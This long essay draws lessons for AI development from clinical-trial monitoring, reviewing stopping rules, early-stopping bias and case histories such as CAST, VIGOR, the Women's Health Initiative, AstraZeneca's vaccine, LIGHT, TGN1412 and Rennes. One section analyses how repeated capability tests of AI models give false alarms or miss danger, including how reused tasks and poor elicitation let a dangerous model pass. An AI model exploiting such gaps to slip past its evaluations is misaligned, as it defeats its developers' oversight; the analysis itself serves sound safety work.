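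A committee can also stop a trial that has almost no chance of succeeding. The usual measure is conditional power, the chance that the trial will still end in a significant result.

The heart trial shows how this can settle a case that the boundaries leave open. Suppose its planners wanted a 90% chance of detecting the benefit they hoped for. With 200 deaths, that benefit would mean about 77 in the treatment group and 123 in the control group. So far, 20 more patients have died in the treatment group than in the control group. For the trial to finish with a significant benefit, about 74 of the remaining 100 deaths would have to occur in the control group. Even if the drug worked as well as the planners had hoped, only about 61 would be expected there, and the chance of 74 or more is under 1%. The committee could therefore recommend stopping without deciding whether the drug was killing people.

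A futility rule can also end a trial of a useful treatment because early results were poor. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* for futility found that such trials could substantially underestimate the treatment's effect, although the overall bias is usually small because few trials stop this way.

Committees usually require less proof of harm than of benefit, partly because evidence of benefit has to persuade regulators and doctors to give the drug to people outside the trial, perhaps for decades. Evidence of harm in an unapproved drug only has to show that it isn't worth giving to the next patient, and patients did not volunteer to help prove beyond doubt that a drug is lethal. The two possible mistakes also have different consequences, since stopping wrongly for harm may lose or delay a useful drug, while continuing wrongly injures people who trusted the investigators.

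There are exceptions. The FDA notes that if a drug seems to be working, a committee may want a more precise estimate of a possible side effect before weighing it against the benefit. A drug that doctors already prescribe widely is another difficult case, because weak evidence of harm may not persuade them to stop prescribing it.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested drugs that suppress extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. People who have these beats are more likely to die suddenly, so by the 1980s many doctors were prescribing such drugs, although nobody had shown that suppressing the beats saved lives. Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had regulatory approval for serious rhythm disorders. The trial, sponsored by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, tested these two and a third drug, moricizine,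 and planned to enrol 4,400 people. Patients first tried the drugs to find one that suppressed their extra beats, and a computer then assigned them to that drug or a matching placebo.

*The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, by DeMets and Friedman, recounts that the trial's investigators were so confident that they proposed to test only for benefit, at a one-sided 5% level. The monitoring committee objected at its first meeting, in March 1987. It asked for 2.5% instead and added a matching boundary for harm, which it called advisory so that it could stop the trial before or after the results crossed it. The trial used a Lan–DeMets schedule that used half of each 2.5% steadily over the trial and kept the other half for the end.

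In September 1988 the committee saw its first results. To stay objective, the members had chosen to see the groups only as X and Y. There had been 3 sudden deaths or cardiac arrests among 576 patients in group X and 19 among 571 in group Y, which was the group taking the drugs. These 22 events were about 5% of the 425 expected, and the committee decided that it was too early to act, whichever group was taking the drugs. The University of Washington calculated a z-score of −3.43, past a harm boundary of −3.22.

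The data behind this apparent failure to apply the rule were incomplete. When staff later searched the hospitals for unreported events, the September figures became 10 on placebo and 22 on the drugs, which would not have crossed the boundary. If the committee had stopped the trial at once, much of its evidence would have disappeared within weeks, and doctors who already believed in the drugs would have had good reason to ignore the trial.

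The trial's coordinating centre was checking the data every month, and in late January 1989 it told the sponsor that the difference had grown. The committee held a conference call on 2 March, learned which group was which, and asked staff to verify the treatment codes and search for missing events. When the committee met on 16 and 17 April, there were 48 events, 35 of them in patients on the drugs. The expected total had fallen to 300 by then, so the trial was 16% complete. The z-score was −3.22, which was past the boundary of −2.97.

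The members considered other explanations, but tests of the pills had found no labelling mistakes, the groups had started out similar, and the harm appeared across different types of patient. Encainide and flecainide accounted for the harm. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives 56 deaths among 730 patients assigned to these drugs and 22 among 725 assigned to their placebos, a relative risk of 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Deaths from abnormal rhythms and non-fatal cardiac arrests together numbered 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The committee recommended stopping both drugs, and told the sponsor the same day and the investigators the next. The investigators published as fast as they could because many people outside the trial were taking the drugs.

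Comparing the corrected September figures with those from April suggests that roughly 13 more patients on the drugs had a sudden death or cardiac arrest during the seven-month delay, against 3 on placebo. Some of the delay came from slow data and some from the committee's choice to remain blinded. The University of Washington lecture argues that blinding makes a committee less objective, because members spend their time debating what they would do if either group were the one being treated, and fall back on what they already believe.

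Moricizine continued in a redesigned trial with a looser boundary for harm (5%) than for benefit (2.5%). This time patients took either the drug or a placebo from the start of the two-week trial period. By April 1991 there had been 12 sudden deaths on moricizine and 3 on placebo in those two weeks. The difference did not cross the boundary for harm, and the committee agreed to meet again in three months. By July the count was 15 to 3, and the chance that the main study would show a benefit had fallen below 10%. The committee recommended ending the trial.

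CAST shows why committees treat boundaries as guides. The calculation covers one outcome and assumes that the data are complete. It does not account for mislabelled pills or for whether the result will convince doctors. According to Ellenberg, a committee may reasonably continue past a benefit boundary if an unexpected safety problem has appeared. But if members continue only because they doubt that the effect can be so large, the boundary was wrong from the start, and they should have asked for a stricter one before seeing the data.

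### Does early stopping exaggerate effects?

Some researchers think that trials stop for benefit too readily. *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit*, a 2005 review by Victor Montori and others, covered 143 trials that had stopped for this reason. Half of them had recorded 66 or fewer of the events that led to the decision, and the typical trial reported that treatment had cut the risk by nearly half, which few treatments do.

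The group then compared 91 trials stopped early for benefit with 424 that had addressed the same 63 questions and run to their planned end (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010, *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*). On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the completed ones. So where the completed trials showed a 20% reduction in risk, the stopped trials would typically show 43%. The gap was largest in trials with fewer than 500 events, and having a formal stopping rule made no difference after accounting for the number of events. For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials together showed no significant benefit.

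Four groups of statisticians replied in letters to the journal, under the heading *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010). Berry, Carlin and Connor objected that the comparison sorted trials by their results. Trials stop early because their results look good, so the stopped trials were bound to look better, just as a drug would if researchers moved every patient who recovered into the treatment group. Goodman, Berry and Wittes added that the average over all trials, stopped and completed, has negligible bias, and that leaving out the stopped ones would introduce bias. Korn, Freidlin and Mooney cited cancer trials whose early results had held up. In one, 26% of patients given both radiotherapy and chemotherapy for oesophageal cancer were alive after five years, compared with none of those given chemotherapy alone. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming accepted that stopped trials overestimate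 benefit, but said that statisticians can correct for this and that it is a poor reason to withhold a life-saving treatment from the control group.

Guyatt, Bassler and Montori answered that hardly anyone makes the correction. When they included the stopped trials in the average, as Goodman had recommended, the ratio was still 0.85. They also suspected that an early success discourages other researchers from running further trials, so evidence that could correct the early result is never gathered.

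Trials that stop early tend to overstate a treatment's effect, but pooling them with the trials that didn't stop can correct for this. *Chapter 11 Sequential methods and trial protocols*, from an online statistics textbook, simulates trials of a treatment whose true effect is 0.35, with ten looks at the data and a Pocock boundary. The average estimated effect was 0.53 in trials that reached significance and 0.23 in those that never did. Averaging every trial equally gives 0.45, which is still too high, but because stopped trials are smaller, weighting each trial by its number of patients would bring the long-run average back to 0.35. A reader with many trials can therefore pool them safely, whereas a committee or a doctor with one stopped trial should expect the true effect to be smaller than it looks. Stopping can still be right when the evidence is strong, since a smaller benefit may be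 well worth having, but the size of the first alarming or exciting result shouldn't be treated as settled.

### False alarms in a series of AI tests

The same arithmetic applies when a developer tests an AI model repeatedly during training. Suppose the developer runs a test of 100 tasks at ten checkpoints and raises an alarm if the model completes 20 or more. The model's true success rate is the share of all possible tasks of that kind that it would complete. Suppose a true rate of 15% is harmless and 25% is dangerous.

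At a true rate of 15%, the model will complete 15 tasks on average, but 10.7% of the time it will complete 20 or more by luck. With a fresh set of tasks at each checkpoint, the chance of avoiding a false alarm at all ten is 0.893¹⁰, or 32%. The developer therefore has a 68% chance of at least one false alarm, even though the model's ability never changes. After a few false alarms, staff will probably stop taking them seriously.

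If the model's true rate is 25%, it has a 10.0% chance of scoring below 20, in which case the test misses the danger. With fresh tasks at each checkpoint, the chance of missing twice in a row is only 1%, so one miss matters less if the work can safely wait for the next checkpoint.

Developers can also reuse the same 100 tasks, since writing good ones is slow and expensive. In the extreme case, a model whose ability has not changed gives the same answers every time, so ten tests provide no more information than one. The chance of a false alarm over the whole series falls from 68% to 10.7%, but the chance of missing a dangerous model stays at 10% however many times staff repeat the test. If the 100 tasks happen to be hard for this model, they will be hard at every checkpoint. Real models' answers vary somewhat, so the true figures will lie between these extremes. Reused tasks are good for measuring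 change from one checkpoint to the next, but a series of reassuring results on them is weak evidence of safety.

Raising the alarm threshold to 25 successes would cut the chance of a false alarm over ten fresh tests to about 6%, but each checkpoint would then miss a dangerous model 46% of the time. A larger test works better. With 400 fresh tasks and an alarm at 80 successes, the chance of a miss at any one checkpoint is below 1%, and the chance of a false alarm over all ten is about 4%. An AI developer with enough tasks in reserve can get four times as much evidence in perhaps a few days, while a trial committee must wait for more patients to fall ill or die.

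The developer could use the 100-task test routinely, hold the 400 tasks back for confirmation, and then judge the model by the second result. The first result is exaggerated in the same way as the result of a trial stopped early. A model with a true rate of 15% scores about 21% on average when it sets off the alarm.

None of this makes up for poor elicitation. A model that can complete only 10% of the tasks with its current tools, but could complete 25% with better ones, will pass no matter how large the test is.

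### When a pause is worth its cost

A boundary tells a developer how surprising a result is. Whether to pause also depends on what a pause would cost and what it would prevent. Let p be the probability that continuing will lead to serious harm, H the harm that a pause would avert in that case, and C the cost of pausing, in the same units as H. A pause costs C for certain and averts an expected harm of p × H. It is worthwhile when p × H is greater than C, or in other words when

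p > C / H

As an invented example, suppose each day of delay costs the developer $1 million, and that if the danger is real, a three-day pause would give staff time to restrict access to the model and avert $600 million of harm. The short pause is worth its cost if the probability that the danger is real exceeds 3/600, or 0.5%. Extending it to 90 days would cost another $87 million. If the extension would avert another $1 billion of harm, that probability would have to exceed 87/1,000, or 8.7%. The extension has to justify its own cost because the developer can get the benefit of the first three days without it.

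Suppose that before testing, staff thought there was a 5% chance that the model's true rate was 25% and a 95% chance that it was 15%. They also think that a model at 25% has a one in ten chance of causing serious harm if work continues, and that a model at 15% is harmless. An alarm on the 100-task test is about 8.5 times as likely at 25% as at 15%, so an alarm raises the probability that the true rate is 25% from 5% to 31%. The probability of serious harm is then 3.1%, which is well above the bar for a three-day pause but well below the bar for a 90-day one.

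So the developer should pause for three days and run the 400 fresh tasks. If the alarm sounds again, the model is almost certainly at 25%, the probability of harm rises to just under 10%, and the long pause becomes worthwhile. If it doesn't, the probability of harm falls below 0.05% and work can resume. The short pause is justified even though about two in three first alarms would be false.

The bar for a short pause is low only if the pause achieves something. If nobody has prepared further tests or can restrict access to the model, waiting three days will avert little harm, so H will be small and the bar may be as high as for a long pause. The cost may also rise faster than the number of days, for instance if a competitor uses the time to take customers. Applying the rule also requires estimating p and H for events that may never have happened before, so reasonable people will still disagree.

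They may also disagree because they count different harms. The developer bears almost all the cost of a pause, but the public would bear much of the harm from a dangerous model. If the developer counted only a tenth of the $600 million, the probability of harm needed to justify the three-day pause would rise from 0.5% to 5%, so it would carry on at the same 3.1%.

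## Trials in which independence or confidentiality failed

The rules on independence and confidentiality gave way or came under strain in four well-known trials, and enough later became public to show how.

### VIGOR and the painkiller rofecoxib

The drug company Merck began selling rofecoxib, under the name Vioxx, in May 1999. Older painkillers of the same type, such as naproxen, can cause ulcers and fatal bleeding in the stomach, and the company hoped that rofecoxib would avoid this. Merck's VIGOR trial tested this in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Half took naproxen, and half took rofecoxib at twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use.

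Fewer patients had ulcers, bleeding and similar stomach problems on rofecoxib (56) than on naproxen (121), according to Yates (2002), a Merck vice-president who wrote to doctors about the results. But 45 patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or other serious clotting event, against 19 on naproxen. If the drugs carried the same clotting risk, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in a thousand trials. There were 16 of the most serious stomach problems on rofecoxib and 37 on naproxen, so rofecoxib prevented about 21 of these, while 26 more patients had a clotting event. Deaths from clotting events were nearly equal, with 7 on rofecoxib and 6 on naproxen.

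Merck had some reason to watch for heart trouble. By 1998, studies had found that drugs like rofecoxib reduced the body's output of prostacyclin, which widens blood vessels and discourages clotting. In the second half of that year, Merck set up a procedure for collecting and classifying possible clotting events in its future trials, as it told the FDA's advisers in *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005). Its earlier trials, in about 5,400 people with osteoarthritis, had shown no excess of such events.

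VIGOR's monitoring board had no cardiologist. Ted Mayer, a lawyer for Merck, said its members were rheumatologists, gastroenterologists and a biostatistician, and called them "a fitting line-up" for a trial about the stomach. He was replying to *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (Krumholz, Ross and colleagues, 2007), a critical article in the BMJ. The board also had not planned in advance how to analyse heart events. Thomas Schnitzer, one of the trial's investigators, told the trade magazine Pharm Exec that the board decided during the trial that it needed to look at them. Merck's procedure ensured that experts would classify each heart attack correctly, but the board had not agreed what level of evidence would lead it to act on the total.

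The board met for the last time in December 1999, before the trial ended. Much of the public account of that meeting comes from an investigation by the US broadcaster NPR, quoted at length in Health Care Renewal's *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest* (2006), a post on a medical blog. The members had seen a growing gap in heart problems between the two groups. They decided it was not serious enough to stop the trial, but asked Merck to analyse it as soon as possible. They later told NPR that they could not tell whether rofecoxib was causing the problems, naproxen was preventing them, or both.

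Because the trial had no placebo group, it was difficult to tell whether rofecoxib was causing harm or naproxen was preventing it. The board would also have seen fewer events than the final 45 on rofecoxib and 19 on naproxen. In patients' first eight months on the drugs, the counts were 29 and 15. But the final figures included 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen, so if rofecoxib was harmless, naproxen must have prevented four out of every five heart attacks. Curt Furberg, an expert on trial monitoring, told NPR that there was no evidence of a protective effect. In hindsight, he and several others thought the board should have stopped the trial. The board could also have recommended something milder, such as telling the patients about the difference.

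According to NPR, Merck wanted to put off the analysis. When the board's chairman, Michael Weinblatt, insisted on it, the company proposed counting only the heart problems reported to it by a date one month before the end of the trial, and he agreed. But according to Schnitzer, the board itself chose the date. The trial kept counting stomach problems after that date but not heart problems, so its report in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000 left out three of the 20 heart attacks among patients taking rofecoxib.

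Leaving out the three heart attacks lowered the ratio of heart attacks on rofecoxib to those on naproxen from about five to one to about four to one, so readers could still have seen the danger if the trial article had presented it clearly. *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) criticises that presentation. The trial article gave the risk of stomach problems on rofecoxib relative to naproxen, but the risk of heart attacks on naproxen relative to rofecoxib. Readers therefore saw a relative risk of 0.2 for naproxen, which the article explained by a theory that naproxen protects the heart. Five years later, the journal's editors published a formal "expression of concern" about the missing heart attacks. Mayer replied that Merck had presented all three at a public FDA meeting in February 2001, and that the journal's editor had admitted under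 oath to knowing about them since August of that year.

NPR also reported on the board's ties to Merck. Weinblatt and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck stock when he became chairman. Soon after agreeing to the cut-off date, while some patients were still taking the drugs, he signed a contract to advise the company for 12 days over two years at $5,000 a day. Another member, David Bjorkman, told NPR that he had not spoken for Merck while on the board, then checked his records and found that he had. A Merck employee attended all the board's meetings, including its private deliberations, and wrote the minutes.

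There is no proof that any of this changed the board's decision. Weinblatt replied that he had always used his independent medical judgement, and that the board had "completed its task" before he began advising Merck. A Merck lawyer said the company's employee had not stifled the discussion. Some of the critics had interests of their own. The BMJ article disclosed that all four of its authors had been consultants to lawyers suing Merck. An investigation commissioned by Merck's directors found that senior managers had acted with integrity. The Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue* quoted a securities lawyer uninvolved in the litigation, who said that such a conclusion from the company's own counsel "cannot possibly be surprising".

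The lack of a cardiologist on VIGOR's board may have mattered as much as the money. Janet Woodcock of the FDA told PBS that when the agency's outside advisers considered the same results in 2001, the cardiologists thought the heart finding was serious, while the gastroenterologists stressed how many people die of stomach bleeding. Of these two specialties, VIGOR's board had only gastroenterology. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake by appointing a panel of biologists to watch for help with weapons, leaving nobody who can judge an unexpected skill at breaking into computers.

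In 2002 the FDA approved a new label for rofecoxib that included the heart findings. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, after the monitoring board of another trial recommended stopping it because of heart problems (Nissen, *ADAPT*, 2006). That trial compared rofecoxib with a placebo, so naproxen could not explain the difference. Merck later agreed to set up two product-safety committees as part of a settlement with shareholders (Scrip, *Merck & Co alters safety monitoring and pays lawyer fees*).

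### The Women's Health Initiative

In the 1990s many doctors believed that taking hormones after the menopause protected women's hearts. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute tested this in two placebo-controlled trials. One tested oestrogen and progestin in 16,608 women with a uterus, and the other tested oestrogen alone in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy.

The institute's director appointed the monitoring board, and institute staff sat in on its closed sessions, as was their practice at the time. Ellenberg, citing an account by board members, writes that the institute would not let the board discuss its recommendations without institute staff in the room. She adds that the institute sometimes pressed the board over what to recommend. The institute's presence is not in dispute, since *Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy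 trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007) lists institute staff among its authors and describes the institute's role openly. It is much harder to know whether the pressure changed any particular recommendation.

The board's preparation was unusually thorough. Before it settled on a monitoring plan, statisticians wrote imaginary results with two thirds of the data in, and each member said whether they would stop the trial, continue it or be undecided. The exercise showed that members cared most about heart disease and breast cancer. The final plan set a boundary for harm from each disease and added a "global index" that counted each woman's first serious event of any kind. The board would consider stopping for harm only if one disease crossed its boundary and the index also pointed to overall harm, with a z-score below −1.0.

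The trial's designers wrongly expected hormones to act slowly, so the main statistic gave little weight to differences in the early years. In 1998 another trial found extra heart trouble in women's first year on the same hormones, and the board saw signs of the same thing in its own data. It asked the statisticians to add an unweighted statistic to every report. By early 2000, heart disease and stroke were both significantly more common on the combined hormones by that measure, but neither had crossed its boundary. The board recommended telling the women in both trials about the risks, and repeated the recommendation in 2001. This was a sensible middle course between stopping and saying nothing, and it did not require the board to reveal any numbers.

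In early April 2002, the statisticians found that breast cancer had crossed its boundary in the combined-hormone trial. There were 160 cases on hormones and 116 on placebo, with a weighted z-score of −3.19 against a boundary of −2.32, and the global index also indicated harm. They told an institute official, and together they planned for a possible stop. The next board meeting was about eight weeks away, so they used the time to analyse two more months of data. The breast cancer score moved to −2.92, still past the boundary. On 31 May the board unanimously recommended stopping, and the institute's director, who was at the meeting, accepted immediately. The trial stopped on 8 July, according to its registry entry, *Women's Health Initiative (WHI)*.

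The institute's staff therefore knew of the crossed boundary weeks before most of the board did, whereas the board usually learns first. This probably did little damage, because two sets of data met criteria that the board had approved in 1998. The delay also did fairly little harm. At the trial's average rate, the hormones caused roughly four extra serious events among the 8,506 women taking them in the three months between April and July.

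The decision on oestrogen alone was less clear. When the board met in November 2003, there had been 144 strokes on oestrogen and 106 on placebo, giving a z-score of −2.54, which did not cross the boundary of −2.79. Cases of heart disease were almost equal, at 166 and 169. Women on oestrogen had fewer hip fractures and, unexpectedly, fewer breast cancers, and the global index was 623 in each group. The board could not agree on a recommendation at the meeting or in later conference calls. The institute then appointed a separate committee to review the results, and the institute ended the trial in February 2004.

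There are good arguments for that decision. The trial was meant to find out whether oestrogen prevented heart disease, and Anderson and colleagues report that continuing was unlikely to show that it did. Meanwhile, healthy volunteers were having more strokes. A sponsor also has the right to decide when its advisers are split. But neither of the plan's two conditions for stopping for harm had been met, and the institute turned to a new committee only after its own board had failed to agree. Because the institute's staff had sat in on the board's private discussions and had pressured members before, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the split was purely scientific. The institute began letting boards meet without its staff only years later. In this trial the sponsor was more willing to stop than some of its board members were, while the usual worry is that a sponsor will be less willing.

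### AstraZeneca's vaccine announcement

On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its covid-19 vaccine was 79% effective in a trial of more than 30,000 people, most of them in the United States, meaning that people given the vaccine fell ill at about 21% of the rate of those given placebo. The figure came from an interim analysis of cases up to 17 February.

The trial's monitoring board had already seen newer results. The US National Institutes of Health had appointed its 11 members to oversee all the main covid vaccines the government was supporting. The Nation Thailand's *AstraZeneca used 'outdated and potentially misleading' data* (2021), based on a letter the Washington Post obtained, describes weeks of exchanges between the board and the company. The board had considered the 79% figure "unstable" because experts had yet to decide whether many possible cases were really covid. At a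 later meeting it saw data up to 16 March, which put the figure at 75%. It advised releasing these data to the company and strongly recommended that AstraZeneca resolve 33 remaining cases, since they could lower the figure to 69%. At 69%, there would be 31 cases on the vaccine for every 100 on placebo, about 50% more than the announcement implied.

Late on a Monday, the board monitoring AstraZeneca's US COVID vaccine trial wrote to the company and US officials that AstraZeneca had chosen the most favourable data over the most recent and complete. Early the next morning, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases announced that the board was concerned about "outdated information". *AstraZeneca's U.S. COVID trial in doubt* (Cortez and Gale, 2021) reports that the board had also contacted the government agency that partly funded the vaccine's development.

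AstraZeneca replied that it had reported a preplanned analysis with a specified cut-off date, and that a preliminary look at the fuller data gave consistent results. It promised the fuller results within 48 hours, according to CIDRAP's *Officials reexamining AstraZeneca COVID vaccine data*. Those results showed 76% efficacy, slightly below the company's headline figure, but the vaccine clearly worked. The board did not accuse the company of playing down side effects.

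Some scientists thought the board had done more harm than the company. Adrian Hill, one of the vaccine's developers at Oxford University, called the board's behaviour "extraordinary" at a time when confidence in vaccines was fragile. Stephen Evans, a specialist in drug safety, said that monitoring boards sometimes disagree with investigators, but usually in private. Anthony Fauci, the director of the allergy institute, called the vaccine "very likely a very good vaccine" and feared that the dispute would only create confusion.

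The board's complaint was still fair. A company may announce a planned interim result, but AstraZeneca's own monitors had already warned that the number might not hold up, and doctors and regulators would have compared 79% with the figures for other vaccines. The decision to go public overnight is harder to defend, because the company could have corrected the figure within days and nobody was in danger in the meantime. Fauci had praised the results on Monday and was "shocked" by the letter, so the board's earlier doubts had apparently not reached him. If they had, officials could have raised the problem on Sunday, when AstraZeneca showed them its planned announcement.

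### The LIGHT trial of a weight-loss drug

Contrave, a combination of naltrexone and bupropion, helps people lose weight but had raised heart rate and blood pressure in earlier trials. The FDA therefore required its maker, Orexigen, to test the drug's effect on the heart. The trial, called LIGHT, compared Contrave with a placebo in 8,909 overweight or obese people at risk of heart disease.

To avoid years of delay, the FDA let Orexigen apply for approval once about a quarter of the expected heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths had occurred, if the results by then ruled out a doubling of risk. The trial would continue, to find out whether the drug raised the risk by as much as 40%. Only the employees handling the application were to see the early results.

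At that first analysis there had been 59 events on placebo and 35 on the drug, an apparent reduction of 41%. The FDA approved Contrave in September 2014 and also found that Orexigen had broken its data access agreement by sharing the results widely inside the company and with business partners. According to the trial leaders' statement, published by Fierce Pharma as *Unauthorized Release of Data Compromised Integrity of Study* (2015), the breach had weakened the FDA's confidence in LIGHT so much that the agency required a new trial to settle the 40% question.

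On 3 March 2015, Orexigen made the results public in a securities filing about a new patent, in which it claimed that the drug benefited the heart. The FDA had expressly asked the company not to disclose them, and its shares rose 32% that day, according to Scrip's *Orexigen soars on CV data that FDA didn't want released*. Steven Nissen, the cardiologist who led the trial, said he and others had pleaded with the company to keep the results confidential.

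The numbers did not justify the claim. The difference between 59 events on placebo and 35 on Contrave has a z-score of about 2.5, but an O'Brien–Fleming-type boundary a quarter of the way through a trial would be above 4. The Hospitalist's *Research improprieties, misleading claims* reports that most of the apparent benefit came from deaths among people who had already stopped treatment, with 12 in the placebo group for every one in the Contrave group. In the second quarter of the trial, the difference reversed, with 43 events on placebo and 55 on Contrave. This brought the totals to 102 and 90, a difference well within the range of chance.

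The trial's leaders released the fuller figures on 12 May 2015 and ended the trial. In TCTMD's *Controversial LIGHT Trial Now Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks*, Nissen said the leaders had not wanted to stop but had no choice, because patients who had read about a 41% reduction could leave and get the drug from their own doctors, and doctors would be reluctant to give anyone a placebo. Orexigen and its partner Takeda accepted the recommendation and stressed that neither superiority nor harm was the reason for ending LIGHT, according to Medthority's *LIGHT study of CV risk in obese patients is terminated early* (2015).

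Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior FDA official, and Bruce Psaty argued in a medical journal that the trial's leaders could have corrected the company's claim by publishing the less favorable results at the halfway point, without stopping the trial. This might have kept some patients in the trial, although it would have disclosed more interim data after the first leak.

LIGHT still had some value, because it ruled out a doubling of risk. At the halfway point, the 95% confidence interval ran from a 34% reduction in risk to a 17% increase, which appears to rule out a 40% increase too. The trial's leaders did not claim to have ruled out a 40% increase, because the trial had ended early. Also, only 37.5% of those assigned to Contrave were still taking it after a year, and a harmful drug can look safe if most people have stopped taking it.

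Nissen began a second trial, and in 2016 he expected full results in another four or five years. Sharfstein suggested that in future investigators should report interim results directly to the FDA and leave the company out. This would have prevented the leak, but only by removing the sponsor from a decision about its own product.

### Where escalation broke

Each of these cases became public by an unusual route. Lawsuits exposed Merck's internal documents, members of the Women's Health Initiative's board published their own account, a newspaper obtained the vaccine board's letter, and Orexigen put its interim results in a public filing. Case reports like these can show how a safeguard fails, sometimes almost day by day, but not how often, because nobody knows how many other committees faced similar pressures. Failures attract more attention than successes, which makes monitoring look worse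 than it is, but confidentiality hides cases in which sponsors influenced a committee.

The table shows where each trial ran into trouble, using the four links of escalation: detection, reporting, judgement and authority.

| Trial | Weakest link | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| VIGOR | Judgement | The board had no cardiologist, no plan for heart events, and a chairman with financial ties to the sponsor |
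| Women's Health Initiative | Judgement | The sponsor took part in private discussions and pressed the board, though nobody has shown that this changed a decision |
| AstraZeneca | Authority | The company announced the older figure despite the board's warning |
| LIGHT | Reporting | Interim results reached people who should not have seen them, and then the public |

In all four trials, the committee received the results by treatment group while there was still time to act, so detection worked at first. In LIGHT, detection failed later because the leak ended the trial that was producing the evidence. VIGOR also had a reporting problem, because the early cut-off kept three heart attacks out of the published article.

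AstraZeneca's board was the only one to get a quick correction from a sponsor that had disregarded its advice. The government had appointed that board, which could write directly to officials who were willing to speak publicly. VIGOR's board asked Merck for an urgent analysis and then had to negotiate the timing with the company.

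## Trials in which harm came faster than a committee could meet

In the four trials above, evidence built up over months, so a committee that met a few times a year could more or less keep up. A first-in-human trial, which gives people a drug previously tested only in animals, can harm participants within an afternoon. It often enrols healthy volunteers, who receive money but no medical benefit, and increases the dose from one small group to the next. These trials are a closer parallel to a sudden jump in an AI model's capabilities than a large heart trial is, because the people in charge know little beforehand and may have only hours to react.

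### London, 2006

TGN1412 was an antibody meant to stimulate regulatory T cells, which help restrain the immune system. Its developer, TeGenero, hired the contractor Parexel to test it at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Each group was to have eight healthy volunteers, six on the drug and two on placebo.

On 13 March 2006, Parexel gave the first dose of the drug at 8 am and the sixth at 9 am, an average of 12 minutes apart. Symptoms began within one to two hours of dosing, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), so the first volunteer had barely had time to fall ill before the last received the drug. By midnight all six needed intensive care. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*, by the hospital's doctors Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, describes their condition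 as a cytokine storm, a runaway release of the proteins that immune cells use as signals. All six survived, but some spent up to 16 days in intensive care and one lost fingers and toes, according to NIBSC, a British institute that tests biological medicines.

Before the trial, the ethics committee received a letter on TeGenero's notepaper saying that the risk of such a reaction was "considered to be low, although it cannot be completely excluded", and that the volunteers' blood would be closely monitored. But monitoring the first volunteer could protect the second only if the results came back before the second was dosed, and the schedule left no time for that. The regulator's medical assessor did not ask about the time between volunteers' doses or how long the laboratory would take to return results. The ethics committee asked about payment, tuberculosis screening and the wording of the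 information sheet, but not about dosing eight people within two hours.

The police looked into sabotage, and NIBSC tested the leftover drug. It was identical to the material that had seemed safe in animals, and nobody had tampered with it. The Royal Statistical Society pointed out that a more cautious schedule might have protected most of the volunteers even from sabotage. Spacing out the doses limits the harm even when nobody has foreseen the cause.

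The British government appointed an expert group under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine. The group advised giving the first dose of a higher-risk drug to one person and then waiting long enough for any reaction to develop (CORDIS, *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*). Its final report made 22 recommendations (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*). The Royal Statistical Society similarly wanted sponsors to propose and justify a gap between volunteers, unless they could show that the risk was low enough to treat people simultaneously.

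A two-hour wait after the first dose of TGN1412 would probably have spared five of the six volunteers who received the drug. But one of the first four volunteers was due to receive placebo, so if Parexel had treated one person and waited, there was a one in four chance that this person would have received no drug and shown no reaction.

### Rennes, 2016

BIA 10-2474 blocks an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance in the body similar to the active ingredients of cannabis. The Portuguese company BIAL sponsored the drug's first trial in people and hired a French contractor, Biotrial, to run it in Rennes. Two inspectors from the French government's social affairs inspectorate later reconstructed what happened in *Enquête sur des incidents graves survenus dans le cadre de la réalisation* (d'Autume and Duhamel, 2016).

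By January 2016, six months into the trial, 84 people had taken the drug, either in single doses of up to 100 mg or in daily doses of up to 20 mg for ten days, with no reports of serious reactions. On 6 January a new group of eight started together, six taking 50 mg of the drug a day and two taking a placebo. Biotrial had treated two people a day ahead of the rest only in the first group, which received 0.25 mg, the dose least likely to cause trouble.

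BIAL and Biotrial chose 50 mg before they had the blood measurements from the 20 mg group. The new dose was two and a half times the previous one, whereas earlier increases in the daily-dose part of the trial had doubled the dose. The inspectors thought the steps should have become smaller as the dose rose, especially since 5 or 10 mg was probably enough to block the enzyme completely. BIAL had reasoned that 50 mg a day would expose people to no more of the drug than a single dose of 100 mg, which volunteers had tolerated. Experts advising the French regulator suspected that above about 40 mg the drug might build up in the body faster than expected. BIAL disagreed, and the inspectors could not determine who was right.

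| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Sunday 10 January, from 8 am | The group takes its fifth dose |
| About 6:30 pm | Other volunteers alert staff to one man's condition, and the duty doctor finds alarming signs |
| 8:23 pm | The duty doctor calls for an ambulance |
| 9:28 pm | The man arrives at Rennes University Hospital |
| About 10 pm | The hospital, short of beds, asks whether Biotrial could take him back for observation, and the duty doctor refuses |
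| Monday 11 January, about 7:55 am | The duty doctor briefs the doctor in charge of the morning's doses |
| 8 am | The other seven volunteers take their sixth dose |
| About 9 am | Biotrial telephones the hospital for news |
| Afternoon | BIAL and Biotrial stop the dosing |
| Thursday 14 January, 4:49 pm | Biotrial sends the regulator an urgent report of the reactions |

The man died on 17 January. Four of the other five people on the drug went to hospital with what the inspectors described as serious neurological problems, and the fifth had no symptoms.

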